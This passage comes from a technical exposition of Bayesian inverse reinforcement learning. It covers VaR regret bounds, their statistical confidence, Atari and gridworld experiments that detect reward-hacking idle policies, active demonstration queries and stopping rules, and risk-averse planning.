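P(v < Y_j) = Σᵢ₌₀^{j−1} C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^{N−i}.

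The designer uses the smallest j for which this probability is at least 1 − δ. The calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the regret distribution.

Brown and Niekum replace the binomial with a normal curve of the same mean, Nα, and the same variance, Nα(1 − α). Their position in the sorted list is

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 draws and α = 0.95, this is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so they would take the 961st smallest regret. For a lower limit on return, the corresponding choice is the 40th lowest return.

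The formula is off by about one place because Brown and Niekum's sum runs up to j instead of j − 1, which gives the ½ the wrong sign. Trinh and colleagues use the exact binomial sum given above. With that sum, the 961st regret gives 94.0 percent confidence and the 962nd gives 95.7 percent. The error is negligible here, but the exact sum is just as easy to compute.

With too few draws, even the largest sampled regret may not bound the VaR with the required confidence. At α = 0.95, the largest of N regrets exceeds the true VaR with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which first reaches 95 percent at N = 59. One of the studies described earlier had 50 draws left after thinning, which give at most 92 percent confidence. The largest of the robot's five regrets would give only 23 percent if they were random draws. At α = 0.99, the designer needs at least 299 draws for 95 percent confidence.

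All these counts assume independent draws, but the sorted list is still useful when the draws are correlated. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) proves that, if the chain mixes fast enough, a value taken from it settles on the true quantile with approximately normal errors. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) states the size of those errors in a form equivalent to

standard error ≈ σ / (f(v)√N).

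Here f(v) is the probability density of the regrets at the VaR. If few regrets fall near the VaR, neighbouring entries in the sorted list are far apart there, and the estimate is poor. The quantity σ² is α(1 − α) for independent draws and grows with the correlation between them.

A simple way to account for the correlation is to replace N with the effective sample size. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) do this in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* when they compute error intervals for quantiles. They warn that the effective sample size is often lower for the tails than for the mean, so the value a program reports for the average regret may be too high for the VaR. To get the effective sample size for the VaR, the designer replaces each regret with 1 if it is at or below the estimated VaR and 0 otherwise, then computes the effective sample size of that series.

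If 1,000 correlated draws carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the designer should take the 99th of 100, either by thinning the chain to 100 draws or by taking roughly the 990th of the original 1,000. The 99th of 100 gives 96.3 percent confidence, while the 98th gives only 88 percent. Treating the 1,000 draws as independent and using the 961st would give about two-thirds confidence.

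This matters for the Atari bounds, where Brown and colleagues use the return at the 5 percent position without allowing for sampling error. If their chains are equivalent to fewer than 80 independent draws, as the step size suggests for most of the games, the bound would have to be close to the most extreme return in the whole chain to give 95 percent confidence.

A designer who computes regret bounds for twenty policies and picks the policy with the lowest bound will tend to pick one whose bound is too low by chance. Recomputing that policy's bound on newly sampled reward functions removes this bias.

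### A worst-case bound for comparison

A bound on regret does not strictly need a posterior. As a baseline, Brown and Niekum derived one from feature counts alone. If the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts Φ_D, the policy's regret under the true reward is w·(Φ_D − Φ). Under the L1 convention, an adversary who wants to make the regret as large as possible puts all the weight on the feature where the two sets of counts differ most:

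max over w of w·(Φ_D − Φ) = maxᵢ |Φ_D,ᵢ − Φᵢ|.

This is called the worst-case feature-count bound. If the robot's demonstrator takes the detour, with counts (4, 0), and the designer is considering the direct route, with counts (5, 4), the differences are −1 and −4 and the bound is 4. The reward that attains it is (0, −1), which penalizes wet floor and gives deliveries no value. The supervisor's ranking is evidence against that reward relative to one that values deliveries, but the bound doesn't take this evidence into account.

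The bound holds with certainty only when the demonstrator is optimal and the designer knows Φ_D exactly, which can take many complete runs. The VaR bound works with fragments of runs and imperfect demonstrations because it compares the policy with the best behaviour under each sampled reward function, rather than with the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Tests in gridworlds and on a simulated highway

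Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9×9 gridworlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and the agent moved in its intended direction 70 percent of the time. The true weights were random, and the demonstrator was optimal. They evaluated the policy produced by Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, because Syed and Schapire's 2008 theoretical bound also applies to it. The table gives the average bound error (how far the bound lay above the true regret) and how often the bound held.

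| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| VaR, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The difference is large, but the theoretical bound is a weak baseline. In these gridworlds every reward lies between −1 and 1, so with a discount of 0.9 every return lies between −10 and 10. No policy can have a regret above 20, so a bound of 47.5 provides no information. The worst-case feature-count bound is a fairer comparison, and in a separate test on policies of varying quality, the VaR bounds were often four times tighter than that bound.

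The test conditions also favored a high success rate. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the sampler used as its prior, gave the sampler the right features, and set β high to match a perfect demonstrator. Under those conditions the true reward behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so the policy's regret under it should fall below the 0.95 VaR in at least about 95 percent of worlds. The 98 percent result is good evidence that the sampler and the formula work, but it cannot show whether the model suits real people.

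Brown and Niekum also tested the bounds on policies of varying quality. They took the policy that was optimal for the true reward and changed its action to a bad one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, every bound except the VaR bound at 0.99 failed more often as more actions were changed. The changes were chosen to be bad under the true reward, which was not available to the sampler, so the true reward was no longer a typical draw from the posterior for evaluating these policies. Nine demonstrations provided enough data to make up for this, and accuracy stayed above 95 percent even for the worst policies.

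Trinh and colleagues later repeated the accuracy test with normalised regret in 5×5 gridworlds with four features. The bounds held in almost all of them, and both the bounds and their errors came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. They calculate that guaranteeing a normalised regret of 0.1 in a set of gridworlds would require about 1.6 million demonstrations under Abbeel and Ng's theory and about 3.7 million under Syed and Schapire's.

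The highway task is closer to a real decision because the designer must rank existing policies after seeing one demonstration. The demonstrator drove for 100 steps without a collision, changing lanes at random but staying on the road. One candidate policy also avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane. Two others stayed on the road, but one ignored other cars and the other, which Brown and Niekum called "nasty", tried to hit them. The bounds are averages over 20 repetitions.

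| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | VaR bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranks the three policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the one that aims at other cars. With a discount of 0.9, a policy's lane counts add up to 10. A demonstrator who divides its time evenly between three lanes has about 3.3 in each, while a driver who keeps to the right has most of its 10 in one. This is the largest difference in the data, since collisions are rarer and produce smaller differences, so the worst-case bound uses a reward that heavily penalises the right lane. The VaR bound is less affected because the posterior gives such a reward little weight, as the demonstrator kept returning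 to the right lane when it could have avoided it.

However, the regret bound for a driver with about 14 collisions is only 0.24 higher than for a driver with none, and Brown and Niekum do not report how much the bounds varied between repetitions. They also judged the ranking by collisions rather than by a known reward, so this experiment cannot show whether the bounds held.

### What the guarantee covers

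A statement such as "a 95 percent confidence bound on the 0.95 VaR" contains two different percentages. The level α = 0.95 means that at least 95 percent of the posterior probability lies on rewards that give the policy a regret no larger than the VaR. The confidence level, 1 − δ, accounts for chance variation in the samples, and the designer can raise it by running the chain for longer. Drawing more samples does not shrink the other 5 percent of the posterior, which only better data or a stronger prior can reduce. The terms are easy to confuse because Brown and colleagues, in their Atari work, call the plain 5th percentile a 95 percent confidence bound, where the 95 percent refers to α.

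If the model is exactly right, the two percentages combine into one, because the true reward can be treated as one more draw. With 1,000 independent draws and a policy chosen without looking at them, the policy's true regret is at or below the 961st smallest of its regrets under the draws with probability at least 961/1001, or 96 percent.

The bound holds only if the features can express the true reward, the likelihood describes how the person chooses, and the prior fairly reflects what was plausible beforehand. The sampling formula does not check any of these assumptions. If β is too high, the bound can fall below the true regret, as in Brown and Niekum's test with noisy demonstrators. If an encoder gives wet and polished floors the same features, every sampled reward will be wrong in the same way.

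*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the likelihood, the assumed link between reward and behaviour, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. It measures these errors by how differently the inferred and true rewards order policies. The analysis covers several models of behaviour, including the softmax model that Bayesian IRL uses. It assumes that the learner sees the person's complete policy, so more data would not solve the problem. The paper is mainly concerned with recovering what a person really wants. A system that only has to imitate can sometimes do well with a wrong reward, but a bound on regret under the true reward can fail if the inferred reward is wrong.

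More data can make a wrong bound look better. Suppose the supervisor repeatedly ranks a direct run above a detour, only because the direct run finishes sooner. The model has no feature for speed, so it attributes the preference to deliveries and wet floor. After 20 such rankings with β = 1, fewer than one draw in a million gives the direct route any regret, and the bound is zero at any confidence level the designer is likely to choose. If the supervisor's real weights on deliveries and wet floor are (0.6, −0.8), the direct route's regret on those two features is 2.6.

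## Using the spread to find bad policies and request new demonstrations

The policy with the highest mean return over the draws may not have the highest tail, which is the return at the edge of the worst 5 percent of draws. Over the robot's five unit-length draws, the direct route had the higher mean (3.8 against 3.04), but the detour had the higher tail (2.4 against −0.2). A designer who looked only at the mean would choose the direct route without noticing that it beats the detour only if wet floor is harmless or good.

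### Reading the mean and the tail together

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the draws, the variance of a policy's value is

Var(w·Φ) = ΦᵀΣΦ.

A policy's value therefore varies most when its feature counts are large in directions where the draws differ most. In the five draws, w₁ has a variance of 0.0224 and w₂ a variance of 0.40, and the two are uncorrelated. The direct route's variance is 25 × 0.0224 + 16 × 0.40 = 6.96, and 92 percent of it comes from wet floor. The detour's variance is only 0.36. If the features have names, the designer can also use this calculation to decide what to ask about next.

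A high mean with a very low tail means that the policy reaches situations where the data leave the reward uncertain. The policy may be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the learned reward without doing the task. It may also be better than the demonstrator and have reached situations that no demonstration covered. The mean and tail look the same in both cases, so this pattern is a reason to watch the policy run before deciding. A high tail does not prove that a policy is safe, because all the sampled reward functions can be wrong in the same way.

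### Idle policies in five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested these warning signs with Bayesian REX. In each game they trained an agent on the true score and saved it at four stages, labelled A (the weakest) to D. They also included a policy that does nothing. Learned rewards often favour long runs, and in Beam Rider an idle player lasts until the emulator ends the game at 99,994 steps.

| Beam Rider policy | Mean | Tail | True score | Steps |
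|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The mean puts the idle policy first and the tail puts it last by a wide margin. This is the method's clearest success.

In Breakout, the idle policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues also evaluated the policy they had trained on the MAP reward. The last two columns give the results after they added two ranked runs, as described below.

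| Breakout policy | True score | Steps | Mean | Tail | New mean | New tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP policy | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Here the tail was a false alarm for the MAP policy, which had by far the best score but by far the worst tail, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper bricks. A designer who chose by the tail would have picked D, which scored about a tenth as much. The idle policy's tail of 1.0 was low, but still higher than policy A's 0.5, even though A played the game.

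In Seaquest, the idle policy passed both tests. The last two columns show the effect of adding one ranked run.

| Seaquest policy | True score | Steps | Mean | Tail | New mean | New tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338.6 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 827.2 | 2,214 | 53.6 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 872.2 | 2,249 | 56.0 | 25.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| D | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
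| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 |

Brown and colleagues evaluated seven policies on both Enduro and Space Invaders: the usual five and the two trained on the mean and MAP rewards. The mean and the tail both ranked all seven in order of true score. The idle policy had the lowest mean in both games, so the tail wasn't needed to rank it last. Its mean and tail were 245.9 and −31.7 on Enduro, and 18.8 and 3.8 on Space Invaders, where enemy fire soon kills an idle player. Of the three games where the mean ranked the idle policy above A to D, Beam Rider was the only one where the tail ranked it below all four.

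### How the length of a run distorts both numbers

If a run lasts T steps and its features average φ̄ per step, its return is T(w·φ̄). T multiplies the average reward per step for every sampled reward function, so even a tiny average becomes a large total over 100,000 steps. Dividing Brown and colleagues' figures by the number of steps removes this effect.

| Policy | Mean per 1,000 steps | Tail per 1,000 steps |
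|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, D | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 1.0 | −15.6 |
| Breakout, D | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Breakout, MAP policy | 11.2 | −42.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Seaquest, D | 24.6 | 11.2 |
| Seaquest, idle | 24.7 | 8.4 |

In Beam Rider and Breakout, the mean per step would have been enough to rank the idle policy last. It would not have been enough in Seaquest, because the sampled reward functions give doing nothing about as much reward per step as playing well. The false alarm in Breakout remains after dividing by length, so length alone did not cause it. Dividing by length also gives no credit for surviving longer, which is a drawback in games where survival is part of playing well.

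Brown and colleagues ran a similar check on Space Invaders. One of them played the game in eight different ways, and they evaluated the whole runs, then only the first 600 steps of each. The tails are in brackets.

| Behaviour | True score | Steps | Whole run | First 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 (89.2) | 47.8 (22.8) |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 (25.9) | 34.6 (15.0) |
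| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 (18.6) | 40.9 (17.1) |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 (20.6) | 33.0 (13.3) |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 83.0 (39.0) | 32.4 (13.8) |
| Fires but avoids hitting aliens | 0 | 867 | 66.0 (29.9) | 30.0 (11.3) |
| Dodges without firing | 0 | 722 | 45.1 (19.8) | 31.3 (11.9) |
| Seeks out enemy fire | 0 | 266 | 0.5 (−13.2) | – |

Hiding came second over whole runs because the player lived so long, but over 600 steps the three highest scorers took the top three places. The margins are small, with hiding only 2.2 behind a run that scored 315. The scores also cover whole runs, so they do not show what the right order at 600 steps would be.

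They also recorded human play at equal lengths in two other games. In Beam Rider, four runs of 1,000 steps were ranked in the right order, including one in which the player moved and fired but tried not to hit anything. In Enduro, four runs of 3,325 steps were ranked in a sensible order, from good driving down to ramming other cars, but all four had negative tails. The good driver scored 177 points and had a tail of −113, worse than the idle policy's −31.7. If both evaluations used the same draws, the tail made competent human driving look riskier than doing nothing. Tails are therefore safest to compare between similar kinds of behaviour, and a negative tail does not by itself indicate a bad policy.

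Comparing policies over equal lengths can still rank them wrongly. An earlier version of Bayesian REX had produced a Beam Rider policy that darted left and right between two enemy firing lanes and stayed alive almost indefinitely. Over 2,000 steps it scored 2.2 points, and it correctly had the lowest mean (28.8) and tail (10.2) of three policies. An agent trained on the true score got 2,135 points, with a mean of 36.7 and a tail of 19.5. The policy trained on the MAP reward got only 649 points, yet its mean was 68.1 and its tail 38.1. Training on one reward from the posterior tends to raise a policy's return under similar rewards too, and here it raised the tail along with the mean. A high mean and tail are therefore weaker evidence that a policy is good if it was trained on a reward from the posterior.

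### What one or two new runs can correct

A person who watches an idle policy for a minute can see that it is not playing. Brown and colleagues used this kind of judgment to correct the posterior. For Breakout, they ranked one run of the MAP policy above the 12 demonstrations and one idle run below them, then sampled again. The two runs added 25 pairs to the original 66. The MAP policy's tail rose from −370 to 289, and the idle policy fell to last place on both measures. For Seaquest, they ranked one 3,000-step stretch of idling below the demonstrations, and the idle policy's mean dropped from 2,472 to −322.

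One run can have such a large effect because long runs have large feature counts. Under the original Seaquest draws, 3,000 idle steps earn about 74 on average, while a whole game by policy A earns 24. With β = 1, if a reward gives two runs returns that far apart, the probability that a judge prefers the lower one is about e⁻⁵⁰, so the new ranking practically rules that reward out. A mistaken ranking of such a run would have just as large an effect. The correction also reduced the returns of the four playing policies from 24–56 to 0.5–3.8, which suggests that most of their earlier return was a reward for staying alive.

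These results are encouraging but not an independent test, because Brown and colleagues evaluated the same behaviours they had just ranked. The results do not show that the new posterior would catch a different exploit. In Seaquest, the new posterior also rated D below B and C, although D had the highest score.

The robot's designer can make a similar correction. Wet floor causes most of the direct route's spread, so the designer shows the supervisor two runs that differ only in wet floor, with Φ = (3, 0) and Φ = (3, 2). The supervisor prefers the dry run. With β = 1, the probability of this ranking under each draw is 1/(1 + exp(2w₂)). Dividing each of the five probabilities by their sum, 2.5, gives the draws' new weights.

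| Draw (w₁, w₂) | Probability of the ranking | New weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.77 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Weighted mean | | | 2.43 | 3.04 |

The detour now has the best mean as well as the best tail. Its own mean has not changed, because the ranking contains no information about deliveries.

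Reweighting old draws avoids running a new chain, but it works only while the weights stay fairly even. If the new weights are vᵢ, the draws are equivalent to roughly 1/Σvᵢ² equally weighted ones, so the five draws here count as 3.9. After a ranking as decisive as the one in Seaquest, nearly all the weight would fall on a few draws, and the designer would have to sample again.

### Choosing the next question

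The designer chose that comparison by looking at the variance. A more general approach is to ask the question whose answer should reveal most about the reward. Let p be the probability, under one draw, that the supervisor prefers the first run, and let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty about the answer in bits. The expected information gain of a comparison is

H(average of p) − average of H(p).

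The first term is large when the answer is hard to predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty that the supervisor's noisy choices would leave even if the designer knew the reward. A good question is therefore one where each draw predicts an answer with high confidence but the predictions conflict. For the five original draws, three possible questions compare as follows.

| Question for the supervisor | Difference in Φ | Expected gain |
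|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (1, 1)? | (2, 0) | 0.01 bits |
| (3, 2) or (3, 0)? | (0, 2) | 0.23 bits |
| The direct route (5, 4) or the detour (4, 0)? | (1, 4) | 0.53 bits |

Repeating the supervisor's first comparison would be almost useless, since all five draws already assign positive reward to deliveries. The best of the three options is to ask about the two routes directly, because that tests the trade-off the robot faces.

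Maximising information gain becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), queries chosen this way beat random ones in low dimensions but needed more answers in the highest dimension tested. The paper's explanation is that the method can favour regions where the data hardly constrain the reward and the sampled reward functions differ only in how they extrapolate. A rule that concentrated on pairs near an unresolved preference held up better. The loss of reliability is a serious concern for a reward with 64 learned features and 12 ranked runs.

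The designer can also ask for demonstrations, and must then choose where each one should start. Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed ActiveVaR, which estimates where the robot's current policy might do worst.

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and compute the policy that is optimal for the MAP reward.
2. For every state s and every draw, compute the policy's regret when it starts from s.
3. Find the VaR of the regret for each state, and ask the person what to do in the state where it is highest.
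4. Add the answer to the data and sample again.

An older rule, Active Sampling, requests a demonstration in the state where the right action is most uncertain. Brown, Cui and Niekum compare it with ActiveVaR in a small gridworld where the robot cannot avoid crossing a blue cell from any of the rightmost states. Active Sampling selects one of these states because the right action there is uncertain. ActiveVaR instead selects a state next to a yellow cell, where a wrong action would have consequences.

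In 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than Active Sampling or random questions. In a second test, the robot performed eight steps from the riskiest state and a simulated person marked the good and bad parts. A method based on information gain learned more from each critique, but it took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 for ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was modest in these worlds, where nearly every state was informative, but much larger when features and rewards were sparse and only a few starting states were informative. In a similar gridworld with a barrier, where the robot could start in any state, random questions needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst regret below 0.01.

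The table-setting robot used the same idea with a different loss. It generated 50 arrangements of the table, found the best position for the vase under each sampled reward function, and measured how far each position was from its best guess. It then requested a demonstration for the arrangement with the highest VaR of that distance. Over 100 simulated trials, this led to smaller placement errors than choosing arrangements at random.

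ActiveVaR can request a demonstration too early in a sequence of choices. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two decisions in a row, adapted here to corridors. At the first junction, one turn is worth +2 and the other −2. At the second, the values are +10 and −10. The robot has no information about which turn is better at either junction. With a discount of 0.9, the VaR of the regret is 22 from the first junction and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR picks the first, even though most of that 22 comes from the later choice. If the robot is equally likely to start at either junction, its expected regret is 10.5. A demonstration of only the turn at the first junction would lower it to 9.5, while one at the second would lower it to 1. This problem would disappear if the person demonstrated the whole run from the first junction, because the run would show the better turn at both.

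### A method with a guarantee

Bajgar and colleagues looked for a rule that provably leads to a reliable policy. Their target is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret exceeds ε with posterior probability at most δ. For each state s and alternative action a, they compute how much better the alternative might be:

max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

PAC-EIG labels the policy's choice in a state correct if its loss is zero, approximately correct if the loss is below ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up along a run, and the total regret can be as large as the biggest single loss divided by 1 − γ. The method starts the next demonstration in the state with the highest expected information gain about these labels.

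Choosing questions for their information about the reward itself would be less efficient, because the robot might ask about the exact penalty for a place it already knows to avoid. Choosing them for their information about the total regret can fail completely. Suppose the robot has a safe action worth 0 and two others worth +50 and −100, but does not know which of those two is which. The safe action has a regret of exactly 50 either way, so a question would reveal nothing about the regret, even though the answer would help the robot choose. With PAC-EIG, the robot still asks, because the labels for the individual actions are uncertain.

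The guarantee rests on a simple argument. As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, some state must have an action that could be clearly better than the policy's choice. A demonstrator who knows the reward would behave differently depending on whether it is, so watching them there yields at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

of information, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The labels contain a finite amount of information to begin with, so dividing that amount by this minimum limits the expected number of demonstrations.

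The limit is very loose. For Bajgar and colleagues' 10×10 gridworld, with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 9 trillion demonstrations, but in the experiment a policy met the condition after about 50. The theorem still establishes that the method cannot keep requesting useless demonstrations forever. It assumes that β is known and that the person behaves exactly as the likelihood describes.

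One earlier method requests demonstrations through states where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld with a jail cell in which every action has the same result, so the demonstrator acts at random there. The earlier method requested demonstrations in the jail every time, which provided no useful information. PAC-EIG and a rule based on information about the reward both found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 random versions of the gridworld.

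In the 10×10 gridworld, where the robot could start in only two places, the best method was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Plain PAC-EIG, to which the theorem applies, did about as well as ActiveVaR. In an 8×8 gridworld with random starting points, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. ActiveVaR is a reasonable default for small problems because it is simple and reuses the regrets already computed for the safety bound.

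An agent can also choose which demonstrations to request in larger problems if a faster approximation replaces MCMC. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested two rules for choosing starting states in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One rule was ActiveVaR, and the other used information about the reward. For each query, the rule selected one of 100 candidate states, and the expert demonstrated ten steps from there. Both rules clearly outperformed random selection.

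If the reward has to work in other environments, the designer can also choose the environment for the next demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first goes through the available environments in turn, then picks the one with the largest estimated information gain. The paper argues that the current reward is also likely to transfer worst to that environment. For the delivery robot, the next demonstration might be on a slicker floor.

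### When there are enough demonstrations

The designer can use the same regret bound to decide when to stop requesting demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues recompute it after every demonstration and stop once the 0.95 VaR of the normalised regret falls below a threshold. The user sets this threshold as a share of the gap between random and optimal behaviour.

The detour starts with a bound of 0.95, because two of the robot's five draws favour wet floor. If the supervisor ranks a dry run above an equally productive wet one, the bound stays at 0.95. A second such ranking lowers it to 0.73 and a third to 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the robot would stop after three. If the supervisor had instead compared the two routes directly and preferred the detour, one answer would have lowered the bound to 0.25. These figures treat the five draws as the whole posterior and omit the allowance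 for a limited sample.

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones on gridworlds, a driving task, Lunar Lander and a task with a lava pit. The convergence rule stops requesting demonstrations when several in a row leave the policy unchanged. The validation rule stops when the policy reproduces every demonstration in a held-out set. They scored each rule with F1, which equals 1 if the rule never stops too early and never continues when the policy is good enough.

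In the gridworlds and the driving task, the regret rule had an F1 near 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. This was not significantly better than the validation rule's F1, so the regret rule's main advantage over that rule was that it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer still, but it was much less accurate. A policy can stop changing because the demonstrations repeat each other, as when somebody guides the delivery robot down dry corridors ten times.

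Stopping too early is the more dangerous mistake. If the prior, features and likelihood are right, it should happen at most about 5 percent of the time, however often the robot checks, because the posterior reflects all the data so far. But each check uses a new, finite set of draws, so repeated checks make it more likely that the bound will fall below the threshold by chance. Before accepting a decision to stop, the designer should confirm it with a longer chain.

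Errors by the demonstrator matter more. In a small experiment, Trinh and colleagues replaced some of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The false positive rate, or how often the rule stopped when the policy was not good enough, stayed below 5 percent until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and then kept rising. The number of demonstrations before stopping showed no clear trend, so the robot did not make up for worse demonstrations by asking for more. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating the person's reliability beforehand and setting β accordingly.

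A further test used demonstrations from 11 people, which were suboptimal 14 percent of the time in a gridworld and 8 percent in the driving task. With a threshold of 0.3, the regret rule stopped after people had demonstrated actions in 22 and 25 percent of the states, while the other rules needed between 45 and 69 percent. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, which was slightly higher than for the other rules but not statistically significant. Ratings are also a weak check for early stopping, because a person looking at a policy can miss a bad choice in a rare state.

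Letting the robot choose its questions with ActiveVaR saved a further 13 percent of the states in the gridworlds and the driving task. This gain is small compared with the factor of 3.45 in the gridworld with a barrier. The saving probably depends on how rare the informative states are.

If the robot already has a safe policy, Trinh and colleagues suggest that it stop requesting demonstrations when the new policy is better by a chosen percentage with high confidence. Their F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00 for improvements of 20 to 60 percent, and most of the errors were stopping late. But the percentage is misleading when the old policy has a negative value. Under the draw (0.6, −0.8), switching the robot from the direct route to the detour raises the return from −0.2 to 2.4, but dividing the gain of 2.6 by −0.2 gives a change of −1,300 percent. Using the difference in return instead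 avoids this problem.

All these versions of the rule average over the robot's starting states. ActiveVaR's own stopping rule instead requires the regret bound to be below the threshold in every state. This stricter rule is better for a robot that might start somewhere unusual, but it will take more demonstrations.

A different kind of stopping rule weighs the information a question would provide against the effort of answering it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) subtracts a penalty for that effort from the information gain of each comparison, and proves that a robot maximising this difference should stop exactly when the difference is negative for even the best remaining question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the rule with simulated users on four control tasks, and the robot stopped at close to the best moment in all of them. The test measured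 success by information minus penalty, after tuning the penalty on 100 simulated users, so it does not show that the resulting policies were good. If the robot could ask only about pairs of equally wet runs, the information from the best question would soon fall below the penalty, and the robot would stop with the wet-floor weight as uncertain as at the start.

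## Computing a risk-averse policy

Some uncertainty about the reward usually remains after all the demonstrations and answers have been used, and the robot still has to act. The methods described so far evaluate existing policies. The designer can also use the sampled reward functions in planning, searching all possible policies for one that performs acceptably under most of the samples. To do this, the designer must choose whether to maximise the average return over the samples, the return under the worst sample, or a mixture of the two.

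### The mean reward or the worst reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that optimising the mean reward gives the lowest expected regret, and it takes only one ordinary planning run. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, a Metropolis sampler combines them into one posterior, and the robot plans for the mean. However, averaging discards the spread. The delivery robot's five unit-length draws average to (0.76, 0), so if it plans for the mean, it treats wet floor as harmless.

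Maxmin methods instead choose the policy with the best worst-case return. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers every reward under which the expert comes within ε of the best possible return. In the paper's example, the expert's route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards meet this condition. A method that must never do worse than the expert under either reward keeps the expert's route, but maxmin switches to the second because its worst return is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's. Huang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the exact maxmin policy in polynomial time if it can solve ordinary planning problems in polynomial time.

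Maxmin is most attractive when some outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can put credible probabilities on the rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass, and forgets about lava. The paper treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A true reward w is more probable if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under w in the training environment. That environment has no lava, so the written reward doesn't determine the weight on lava. The robot then draws rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst one.

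In gridworld experiments, the risk-averse robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava feature and relied on 50 raw sensor values. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The labels are not a linear function of the sensor values, so it was harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

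The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Planning for the worst draw also ignores how probable that draw is, so a reward function that appears once in 10,000 draws can determine the whole policy. Running the sampler for longer can make the worst case worse but never better.

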